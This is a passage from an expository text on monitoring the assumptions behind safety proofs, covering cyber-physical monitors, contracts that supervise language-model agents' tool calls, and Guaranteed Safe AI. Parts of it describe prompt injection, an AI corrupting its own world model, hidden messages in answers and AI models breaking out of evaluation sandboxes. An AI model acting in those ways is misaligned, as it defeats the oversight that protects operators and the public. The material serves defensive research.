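The difficulty is that a monitor inside the component receives only the inputs that the component reads. Sokolsky and colleagues show this with a program that calculates the distance travelled from a stream of GPS readings. The program assumes that each reading is a line of three numbers (time, latitude and longitude), that times never decrease, and that latitudes and longitudes are within their usual ranges. They wrote two versions. One reads number after number and ignores line breaks, while the other reads a line at a time and uses the first three numbers on it. Both are correct if the input meets the assumption, and the method produces the same monitor for both, which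 checks the ranges and the order of the times. The versions respond differently when the input changes:

| Change in the input | Version that reads number by number | Version that reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds altitude to each reading | Reads the altitude as the next time; the monitor soon raises alarms | Ignores the altitude; correct result |
| The line breaks disappear | Correct result | Uses only the first reading; wrong result and no alarm |

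In the last case, every value the program reads is within its range, so the monitor detects no violation. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest ending the stream with the number of readings it contains, which would reveal that some were lost.

Before deployment, they check that the monitor never raises an alarm when the input meets the assumption. They cannot yet show that it always raises one when a broken assumption leads to a wrong result. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly notes that, in physical systems, engineers cannot monitor every verified property directly, and that a monitor is valid only if the software correctly translates physical states into the events the monitor observes.

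### Verifying under explicit assumptions

The monitor for the GPS program gives a yes or no answer, but a vehicle's assumptions often concern things it cannot observe directly, such as its exact position. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses monitors that output a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that an assumption holds given the observations so far. In this method, engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions, build a calibrated monitor for each assumption, and combine the monitors' outputs into one number.

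These are closed-loop proofs, like the one for the racing car, and they need assumptions about the starting state, the equations of motion and the observation model. To find sufficient assumptions, Ruchkin and colleagues divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small cells. They can discard some cells quickly because a simulation fails there, and they run the verification software on the rest. Together, the cells where the proof succeeds form a sufficient assumption.

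No single monitor could check an assumption of this form, so it is split into parts that existing techniques can monitor, and the parts are joined by a logical formula. The formula is usually "A₁ and A₂", but for a vehicle with two redundant sensors that needs only one of them, it would be "A₁ or A₂". The formula must imply the original assumption, so the monitored condition can be stricter than the original but never looser.

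### What a calibrated monitor is

A monitor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the assumption actually holds. Of all the moments when it reports 0.8, the assumption should hold in 80%. Write M for the monitor's output and P(A | M = p) for the probability that the assumption holds when the output is p. Ruchkin and colleagues use three measures of error:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of |P(A | M) − M|.
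- Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest value of |P(A | M = p) − p| for any p.
- Conservative calibration error (CCE) is the largest value of p − P(A | M = p) for any p.

Conservative calibration error (CCE) measures only overconfidence. Ruchkin and colleagues introduced it because missed alarms are unsafe, while false alarms are not. They call a monitor conservative if its CCE is zero or less.

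Suppose a monitor reports 0.9 half of the time and 0.5 the other half. The assumption holds in 80% of the cases where it reports 0.9 and 70% of the cases where it reports 0.5. Its ECE is the average of 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.15, and its MCE is 0.2. Its CCE is only 0.1, because CCE doesn't count the error at 0.5, where the monitor's confidence is too low.

Monitors rarely come out calibrated, so the researchers correct them afterwards with a standard technique called Platt scaling. It replaces each output m with

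m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c·log(m/(1 − m)) + d))

They fit the constants c and d to recordings for which they know whether the assumption held. A weight λ sets how heavily the fit penalises overconfidence. At λ = 0.5, the fit penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, and higher values make the monitor more cautious.

### Combining two confidences

Suppose one monitor reports a confidence of 0.9 that the vehicle is in a state covered by the proof, and another reports 0.8 that it is moving as the model predicts. The proof requires both assumptions to hold. If they are independent and the monitors are perfectly calibrated, the probability that both hold is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

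Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, so the product is never far off in this example. Assuming independence is riskier with redundant sensors. If the proof needs only one of two sensors to work, and the monitors report 0.9 and 0.8, independence gives a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 that at least one works. If the same mud can cover both sensors, the true probability may be as low as 0.9, which raises the chance of failure fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.1. Ruchkin and colleagues warn about assumptions that share a cause of failure.

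They also consider a weighted average, which gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. With equal weights, it would give 0.85 here, which is too high because the probability that both assumptions hold can't exceed the probability of the less likely one. Two other methods, logistic regression and a Bayesian estimate that updates over time, learn from data how to combine the outputs. They need recordings in which both monitors ran together, whereas if the outputs are simply multiplied, separate teams can develop the monitors without sharing data.

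For two monitors, Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error of the combined confidence. If the monitors' maximum calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂, the ECE of the product is at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

√(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

With errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.04, the limit is about 0.14. The corresponding limit for the weighted average is never below 0.5, which is too loose to be useful. These results also assume conditions on how the monitors and assumptions depend on one another. One condition is that knowing the combined confidence does not make the individual monitors more variable. This is "difficult to prove", though it held in all the paper's experiments.

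Overconfidence is harder to limit. If the product of the two confidences is x, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). Even with perfectly calibrated monitors, a product of 0.9 therefore guarantees a probability of only 0.81, and a product of 0.5 guarantees only 0.25. Engineers who want a more cautious estimate can square the product, which turns 0.72 into 0.52.

### From assumptions to safety

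The combined confidence estimates whether the assumptions hold, but an operator wants to know whether the vehicle will be safe. The two can differ, because a vehicle may stay safe after an assumption has failed. The main theorem limits the ECE of the combined confidence as a prediction of safety. The limit is the sum of three quantities:

- the proportion of runs that turn out safe among those that the model cannot reproduce
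- the proportion that turn out safe among those that the model can reproduce but that violate the assumptions
- the ECE of the combined confidence as a prediction of the assumptions

If these are 5%, 10% and 0.1, the confidence differs from the true probability of safety by at most 0.25 on average. The theorem is therefore useful only if a system usually fails when its assumptions fail. Ruchkin and colleagues give the example of a proof that assumes zero measurement noise. Every real sensor violates that assumption, so the monitor would almost always raise an alarm and predict nothing.

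A separate theorem bounds overconfidence under weaker conditions. If the assumptions are sufficient for the proof, and the combined confidence overstates their probability by at most e, then it overstates the probability of safety by at most e, because the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold and safety is therefore at least as likely as the assumptions. If broken assumptions are often harmless, the operator gets more false alarms but no additional false reassurance. The bound depends on the real vehicle matching the model, so that match has to be one of the monitored assumptions.

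### The hill-climbing car and the underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tried the method on two simulated systems, each with a neural network as its controller. One is the underpowered car from the early tests of Verisig, which counts as safe if it reaches the top of the hill within 110 steps. Its proof needs two assumptions:

- The starting position and the sensor errors are in a combination for which the proof succeeded. The monitor keeps a large sample of possible combinations and adjusts their weights as observations arrive.
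- The car moves and measures as the model predicts, on the gentler of two hills. The monitor tests whether the model could have produced the last six observations.

In each run, the simulator chose one of the two hills at random. The researchers recorded 2,002 runs.

The underwater vehicle must stay between 10 m and 50 m from the pipeline, the range of its side-looking sonar. Its sensors report its heading and its distance from the pipe in the direction the sonar points. The model includes a parameter for the delay in the heading estimate when the vehicle turns. The researchers collected 194 runs. Each begins with the vehicle 12 to 22 m from the pipe and heading towards it, so the vehicle must turn sharply left before it comes within 10 m. The proof assumes that the present distance and heading lie in the verified region, and that the vehicle moves and senses as the model predicts. Some runs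 start outside the verified region. In a third of the runs, on average, a fin sticks and limits the turning rate, so the vehicle does not move as the model predicts. The monitors had to predict whether the vehicle would stay in range for the next 30 seconds.

They tuned the monitors on half the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times with different halves. The table gives the average results for predicting safety. "Ranking" is the probability that a safe case receives higher confidence than an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

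| Monitor | Car: ECE | Car: ranking | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or present state only | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Match with the model only | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.917 |

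The car example shows why one monitor is not enough. The monitor for the car's starting conditions recognised violations of its own assumption almost perfectly, with a ranking score of 0.987, but scored only 0.699 for safety because it had no information about the steeper hill. Combining the monitors helped much less for the underwater vehicle, where the monitor for the vehicle's present state did almost as well alone as the product of the monitors.

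Broken assumptions usually preceded failures, as the main theorem requires. When at least one assumption was false, the car still succeeded in 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed in range in 6%.

The product was overconfident in both experiments, with a CCE of about 0.18. Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors with λ = 0.8. For the underwater vehicle, this lowered the product's CCE to −0.08, making it conservative, but raised its ECE from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, the CCE hardly changed. The remaining overconfidence was in the reports of 0.9 and above, which an operator would rely on most. They suggest using such monitors as an early warning "rather than a final arbiter of safety".

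### What the monitors can miss

The method covers only assumptions that somebody has written down. Ruchkin and colleagues see an advantage in not needing a complete list of hazards, and the stuck fin supports this. Neither assumption mentions fins, but a stuck one makes the vehicle turn more slowly than the model predicts, and the monitor can detect the difference. Similarly, a lost laser ray on the racing car would contradict the formula for the laser readings. But a hazard that does not affect any modelled quantity would go unnoticed. If a fishing net hung between the vehicle and the pipe, the vehicle would match its model until it hit the net. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes monitors for design-time assumptions and separate ones for risks that become known only in operation.

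Calibration needs recordings in which someone knows whether each assumption held. A simulator supplies this automatically, but at sea someone would have to determine the vehicle's true position independently. The monitor's confidence also depends on how often the assumptions fail in the recordings. Suppose a set of observations is twice as likely with a stuck fin as with a working one. If a third of all fins stick, as in the simulation, the chance that this fin works is 50%. If one fin in 1,000 sticks, the chance is 99.8%. A monitor calibrated on the simulated runs would report 50% in both cases and raise many false alarms in a fleet with reliable fins. In conditions harsher than those in the recordings, it would be overconfident.

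Taking the product of the two monitors' outputs also assumes that the monitors are more independent than they are. The monitor for the underwater vehicle's present state predicts its movement with the same model that the other monitor checks. When a fin sticks, the model is wrong, so the estimate of the vehicle's position may be wrong too. Ruchkin and colleagues list monitoring the assumptions of other monitors as a longer-term goal.

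An alarm must also come early enough to be useful. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify five things for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. The deadline can be short, as with the racing car. If a monitor needed four successive scans to detect lost laser rays, the car would travel about 0.7 m between the first scan and the fourth, and it hits the wall if it starts its turn only 0.3 m late.

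### How often researchers state their assumptions

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, whose survey supplied the formula linking abstract and operational guarantees, also examined which assumptions researchers write down. They reviewed 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

The researchers used grounded theory, a social science method of deriving categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. They first collected passages that stated a guarantee, an assumption behind it, or what would happen if the assumption failed, using phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as cues. They then developed 14 tags for assumptions and 9 for guarantees, merging and splitting them until they fitted all the passages, and sorted the 14 assumption tags into four broad categories.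 One assumption can have several tags. For example, a time limit on a perception system counts under both timing and perception. To check consistency, they coded 10 to 20% of the sample twice.

Of the 637 tags given to the 423 assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, meaning how the system was simplified and how well the simplified version fits the real one. External constraints, such as other agents and faults, made up 19.0%, and physical conditions, such as motor limits and the starting state, 18.7%. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Few of the assumptions behind safety guarantees concerned perception, although the assumptions that failed for the racing car and Ingenuity were about sensing.

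Assumptions about neural networks were rarer still, although many of the systems contained such networks. Most papers treated a network as just another mathematical function. The assumptions that were stated about networks usually described a property fixed in training, such as a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. When Li and colleagues wrote the assumptions in formal notation, only 1.7% of the elements they needed referred to neural networks.

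On average, a paper stated about four assumptions, but calculating the stopping distance alone requires at least five. The comparison is rough, because a single stated assumption can cover a lot, but it suggests that many more remain unstated. The survey cannot count those because it covers only what is written in the papers.

Li and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tagged statements by hand, and their broad tag for abstraction may have absorbed some about sensing, perception or neural networks, in which case the true shares for those topics are higher. They selected papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favours modelling and verification over perception. They also left out security, real-time scheduling and human-machine interaction. Authors may also omit assumptions because of page limits, so a gap in the literature may not exist in deployed systems.

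They ask authors to state whether a guarantee depends on the starting state, what quality of sensing it needs, and which measurable properties of a neural network it relies on. For guarantees that involve chance, they recommend the form

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data collected before deployment, and Ω is what happens in operation. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99% of the data sets that engineers might have collected would give a guarantee that holds in at least 95% of runs. These two numbers are more useful for building a monitor than a statement that sensor noise is "bounded".

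*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a small survey of engineering practice. Its 34 respondents most often monitored autonomous systems by checking the values and ranges of variables (29%), as the monitor for the GPS program does. Checking requirements came next (21%). The most common response to a violation was to notify a human operator (30%).

### Contracts for language-model agents

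Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to software agents, in which a large language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks an agent's sequence of tool calls against assume-guarantee contracts in temporal logic. The agent determines some of the conditions in a contract, such as which tools it calls and with what values. Its environment determines the others, such as what a tool returns, what the user writes and which permissions the agent has. Only the environment's conditions may appear in an assumption.

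In one example, the contract requires an approval before any refund and limits each refund to 42 dollars. If the agent proposes a 50-dollar refund after approval, ContrAgent rejects the call before the payment tool runs and returns an explanation to the agent, which can then try something else. The check uses no language model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same verdict.

At every point in a run, each contract has one of three values:

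- ACTIVE means that nothing has gone permanently wrong. The agent may still owe an action, such as a confirmation message after a refund.
- FAIL means that the agent has broken the guarantee and no later action can repair it, while the assumption may still hold.
- IDLE means that the assumption has failed and nothing later in the run can repair it, whatever the agent does.

Suppose the refund contract assumes that a policy service always supplies valid authorisation data. If the service returns invalid data, the contract becomes IDLE. ContrAgent gives the environment and the agent separate verdicts, so this run counts as an environment failure, not an agent violation. Under a plain implication, the run would look the same as one in which everything worked. In live use, ContrAgent can also withhold the invalid data from the agent, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

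IDLE does not record how the agent behaved after the assumption failed, so an agent that stopped issuing refunds and one that paid every request would get the same value. The order of events also does not matter when ContrAgent evaluates a recorded run. If the agent issued an excessive refund and the policy service broke down an hour later, the final value would be IDLE, and the refund would not count against the agent. Xiao and colleagues note that blame can remain provisional until a run is complete. One solution would be Misra and Chandy's rule for circular assumptions, which would hold the agent to its guarantee until one step after the assumption fails. In live use, ContrAgent would have blocked the refund in this example, so the problem would not arise.

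Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks. In SOPBench, an agent handles customer requests in seven areas, including banking and healthcare, and must refuse those that written procedures forbid. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
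| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker version of the model, putting the procedures in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

ContrAgent did less well against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 language models, ContrAgent reduced the proportion that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others worked through the text of its reply, which the contracts did not cover.

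These benchmarks measure how well ContrAgent detects or prevents harmful behaviour by agents, not how accurately it recognises a failed assumption. In Xiao and colleagues' refund example, the assumption is "true", so it can never fail. Two of the team, Xiao and Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent began as a version of that company's open-source software. The team wrote the contracts with the help of a language model and had people inspect them before use. ContrAgent also relies on the surrounding software to report every event faithfully, and Xiao and colleagues do not address how to protect those reports from tampering.

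## Guaranteed safe AI: the world model as a set of assumptions

A contract on an AI agent's tool calls covers what the agent does inside the software, but not what happens in the world as a result. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proving that an AI system's effects on the world stay within acceptable limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the approach. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The paper focuses mainly on future systems whose abilities could make them dangerous.

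They argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in such systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also depend on assumptions about the world. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably low, but that may change once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Guaranteed safe AI also relies on such assumptions, but requires developers to write them down in a mathematical model that other people can examine.

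### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose that an AI system schedules the power stations of an electricity grid. Under this approach, its developers need three things besides the AI system:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. Here it would describe how the grid responds to any schedule, given demand, the weather and the condition of the equipment.
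- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. It might require that the probability of a blackout in the next 24 hours be at most one in a million.
- A verifier, which checks whether a schedule meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

A schedule takes effect only if the verifier approves it. Nobody needs to understand how the AI system found the schedule, so the system can be a large neural network that its developers cannot interpret.

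The paper's appendix makes this exact. Let S be the set of states of the world, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A policy π chooses actions based on past observations and actions. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Δ(O × S) is the set of probability distributions over the system's next observation and the world's next state, and P indicates that m returns a set of such distributions. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system is guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range.

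A verifier's result may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes correct with enough computation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof that people can read and check), and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. Their definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, which is demanding when the system can do many things.

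### Uncertainty inside the model

The world model returns a set of distributions because its builders are uncertain in two ways. If they believe that a storm will hit the grid with a probability of 10%, they can put that number in the model (Bayesian uncertainty). If they know only that the probability is between 1% and 20%, the model has to include the whole range (Knightian uncertainty). The verifier must then prove that the specification holds in the worst case. If a schedule leads to a blackout in one out of 1,000 storms, the worst-case probability of a blackout is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, which is 200 times the permitted risk.

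People can be modelled in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest using nondeterminism instead, where the model lists each person's possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must prove safety for all of them. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer modelled the intruding pilot this way in their work on ACAS X, but still had to limit what the pilot could do.

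The aim is a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, explains in her early 2025 reply *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such a model has to be accurate but not exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For the same reason, the model does not need complete data on the starting state.

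### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column below adds what people would still have to take on trust.

| Level | World model | Left to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the way the system is built | The training data resemble the conditions of use |
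| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | The simulator is right where nobody has tested it |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models. People test whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have written | It is also right where no human has written a model |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited | The experts noticed every important omission |
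| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The laws apply, and measurements of the starting state are good enough |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the world |

Few useful specifications can reach Level 5. A correctly executed sorting program can return its list in the right order in every possible world, but no schedule can prevent blackouts in all of them. The learned image models for the taxiing aircraft are roughly at Level 1.

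One system can combine levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers might model sensors at Level 5 and social phenomena much less rigorously. Păsăreanu and colleagues similarly let the network's estimates for the taxiing aircraft take any value and relied only on a model of the aircraft's motion.

The paper's rating of Level 4 or 5 for hand-written world models seems too generous. One of its examples is 2020 work on self-driving cars by Ivanov and others, probably the proof for the racing car, whose formula for the laser readings was wrong in the hallway it described. A clear model can still leave something out, so hand-written models need the same formal check against physics as any other before they belong at Level 4.

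For systems too complex to model by hand, the paper suggests that language models could write the world model as a program, or that a learning system could infer it from data. Ammann would not fully automate this, because a mistaken or deceptive AI system could then introduce errors into the model meant to constrain it. She would use narrow AI tools to assist human experts, who could still audit the result.

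### From the contract to a bound on total risk

A certificate from the verifier amounts to an assume-guarantee contract (A, G). G is the safety specification, and A is the assumption that the world model is adequate, meaning that the real world behaves in one of the ways the model allows. The verifier proves that G holds if A does, so a certificate can be valid even when A is false. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model makes its designers' assumptions explicit and that these assumptions may hold only part of the time.

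This makes it possible to calculate how much a certificate is worth. Suppose that the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε when the world model is adequate, and that the model is inadequate with a probability of at most δ. Harm can happen with an adequate model or with an inadequate one, so

P(harm) = P(harm | A)·P(A) + P(harm | not A)·P(not A)

In the first term, P(harm | A) is at most ε and P(A) is at most 1. In the second, P(harm | not A) is at most 1, because the proof does not limit it, and P(not A) is at most δ. Therefore

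P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

With ε = 0.000001 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.010001, or about 1%. Making ε a thousand times smaller would leave the bound at about 1%, while reducing δ to 0.001 would lower it to about 0.1%. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on δ, the probability that the model is wrong, and a certificate that states only ε omits nearly all of the risk that the bound allows.

The bound is an upper limit, and the actual risk may be lower because some failures of the model will be harmless, as when a vehicle on a slippery road happens to be going slowly. If one failure in 20 led to harm, the total risk in this example would be about 0.05%, still 500 times ε.

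Dalrymple and colleagues give a related calculation in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.0001, this bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. This favours certificates that cover a short period and then need renewing, which the paper also recommends.

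The proof gives ε, but δ must be estimated separately. For a vehicle's stopping distance, engineers can measure braking on many roads and count how often it falls below the assumed value. Grid operators have decades of records. For an AI system that does something nobody has done before, there may be no such records, and δ is then a judgement that experts can reasonably dispute.

### What is harder than for a vehicle

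A vehicle's designers can write down its operating domain, but an AI assistant that answers questions for the public has no comparable limits. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a specification that forbids harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient and their situation. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which Ammann counts among the most substantial criticisms of the approach, gives the example of misinformation. Somebody might post a chatbot's answer on social media, use it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the builder of the world model would not know whose minds to include.

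People are also difficult to include in the model because there is no known limit on how a message might influence its reader. By contrast, the laws of motion limit what a driver or pilot can do, and a model can allow everything within those limits. When a commenter asked Ammann how to make a sound over-approximation of human psychology, another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but added that nobody knows a good value for that number. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the world model must nevertheless include the social and mental worlds, along with an explicit model of what the AI system and its user both take for granted. To make proofs possible, it proposes building these from symbolic AI or ordinary software instead of neural networks. That would require the kind of understandable and accurate model of people that Dalrymple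 and colleagues doubt anyone can build.

The most serious difficulty is that the AI system's own choices affect whether the model is adequate. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose that a system compares 10,000 plans and the model makes 100 of them look much better than they are. The model is wrong about only 1% of plans, but a system that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome will probably pick one of those. The δ in the bound must refer to the plan that the system chooses, so in this case it is close to 1. A better planner, which searches more plans, is more likely to find the errors. An attacker who searches for conditions that a vehicle's specification got wrong has the same effect, but here the system does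 the searching as part of its normal operation.

A system's own actions can also change the world that the model describes. In the driving contracts, the equivalent would be a controller that can steer off its map. Dalrymple and colleagues write that powerful AI will probably create new situations, so developers should assume that conditions will shift. For world models based on physics, they propose that the specification also forbid the system to move beyond the conditions in which the theories are known to be accurate. This turns the assumption into a requirement, but it works only for limits that the designers know about. To forbid the racing car to enter a hallway with shiny walls, the designers of its proof would first have had to realise that shiny walls mattered.

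Isolation is an assumption of the same kind. If a world model contains no route from the test environment to the outside, a verifier can correctly prove from it that nothing an AI model does will reach a real organisation, even if such a route exists. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations that were supposed to be isolated from them.

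### Is a proof about a model worth having?

Dickson notes that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His example is the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor were defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect verification of the software would leave the other 80%. He expects similar limits for AI and concludes that researchers can at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

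Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that an imperfect model can still support true conclusions if it soundly over-approximates the world. She also disputes that the approach promises certainty. Agustin Martinez Suñe makes the same point in a comment on Dickson's essay, noting that the safety specification may contain probabilities of harm, so a guarantee need not mean a failure rate of zero.

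These replies are logically correct, but they leave developers with two conflicting tasks. The model must allow everything that can happen, yet exclude enough that the verifier can approve some useful action. In the proof for ACAS X, allowing for the worst possible pilot greatly increased the distance needed for a safe climb. Allowing for the worst possible behaviour of a whole society would probably rule out every action.

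Ammann's own example of a good abstraction shows how hard soundness is to achieve. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, representing the soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as she acknowledges, nobody has certified a limit on the abstraction's error. The abstraction is accurate but not sound, so it does not show that sound models of such systems are within reach.

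Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The AI systems they fear most could make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough to plan in. If it is, they argue, a sufficiently accurate world model must also be possible. But that model might exist only as an uninterpretable network inside the dangerous system. It does not follow that people could write or audit one, or that they could do so before the dangerous system exists.

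They also observe that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems to be the most persuasive part of the defence. Testing a chatbot and releasing it also involves a δ, the probability that users will behave unlike the testers, but it isn't written down anywhere. Critics can correct an explicit model, but a formula can also hide a gap, as the observation model for the racing car did.

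### Biology as a test case

Dickson and Ammann disagree most concretely about DNA synthesis machines. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that could verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and nobody could measure the starting state of each one. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds adds that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

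Ammann answers that nobody needs to simulate the body to rule out infection. An engineer could compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model how each pair interacts in a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. The test is conservative, and she notes that it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

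Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, proposes something simpler in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would involve no biology because it would show only that the machine cannot make anything that is not on the list.

Both replies succeed by proving less than the original proposal aimed to. Ammann's test covers infection, but a sequence can do harm in other ways, such as when somebody inserts it into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which Dickson mentions. Even a complete version of Omohundro's proof could allow a dangerous sequence that the board approved by mistake. Both replies still rest on much better assumptions than "the simulation of the human body is accurate", because people can examine the list entry by entry. Dickson would still object that a buyer cannot easily confirm that the machine on the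 bench is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular device, but these work only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### Narrow domains

Ammann considers the approach best for non-chaotic domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. Many narrow applications could still add up to broad coverage if developers had an efficient way to build them.

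The AI system inside a narrow application may still be very capable, so the developers also have to prevent it from passing hidden messages or instructions in its answers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that an answer is both correct and the only correct answer. The system can then either give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Most tasks, however, have many correct answers. If 1,024 schedules would all keep the grid safe, the choice among them could convey up to 10 bits. Ammann suggests that developers could limit this number instead of requiring a unique answer.

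A commenter on her post, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, finds this retreat to narrow domains frustrating. He writes that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI when arguing that it is important. Another commenter asks what share of economically valuable work would meet Ammann's conditions.

She answers the charge of irrelevance by arguing that narrow applications could protect the things a dangerous AI system would attack. Verified software in power and water systems would give a dangerous AI or a human attacker fewer ways in. She cites DARPA's HACMS programme as having established that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs, which overstates its results. HACMS gives strong evidence for the value of verified isolation, but the red team still found ways to make a vehicle crash and to violate a geofence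 because the specifications were wrong.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that safety guarantees are unreachable for increasingly capable AI systems, so developers must either limit the systems' power or accept a risk they cannot remove. Part of its argument defines AI as technology for domains where nobody can enumerate what safety requires, so its conclusion that no system can be both AI and safety-critical follows from the definition. Proofs do not always need enumeration, since the stopping formula covers infinitely many speeds in one line. Guaranteed safe AI also offers a third choice, to leave the system's abilities alone and limit which of its outputs take effect. That choice is available only in domains where the world model is good enough to judge those outputs.

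### Monitoring and shutdown

To deal with a doubtful world model, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the AI system in operation and disabling it if observations contradict the model. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they add a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

Ammann describes black-box simplex, a form of runtime assurance that needs a proof only for the next few steps. At every step, the verifier checks whether a conservative backup controller could still recover if the advanced controller continued for a little longer. If not, the backup takes over. The verifier therefore does not have to predict everything the advanced controller might ever do.

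The bound on total risk can include such a monitor. Let d be the probability that it detects an inadequate model in time, and b the probability that the backup then fails to prevent harm. An inadequate model can now lead to harm only if the monitor misses it, or if the monitor detects it and the backup fails:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ·(1 − d + d·b)

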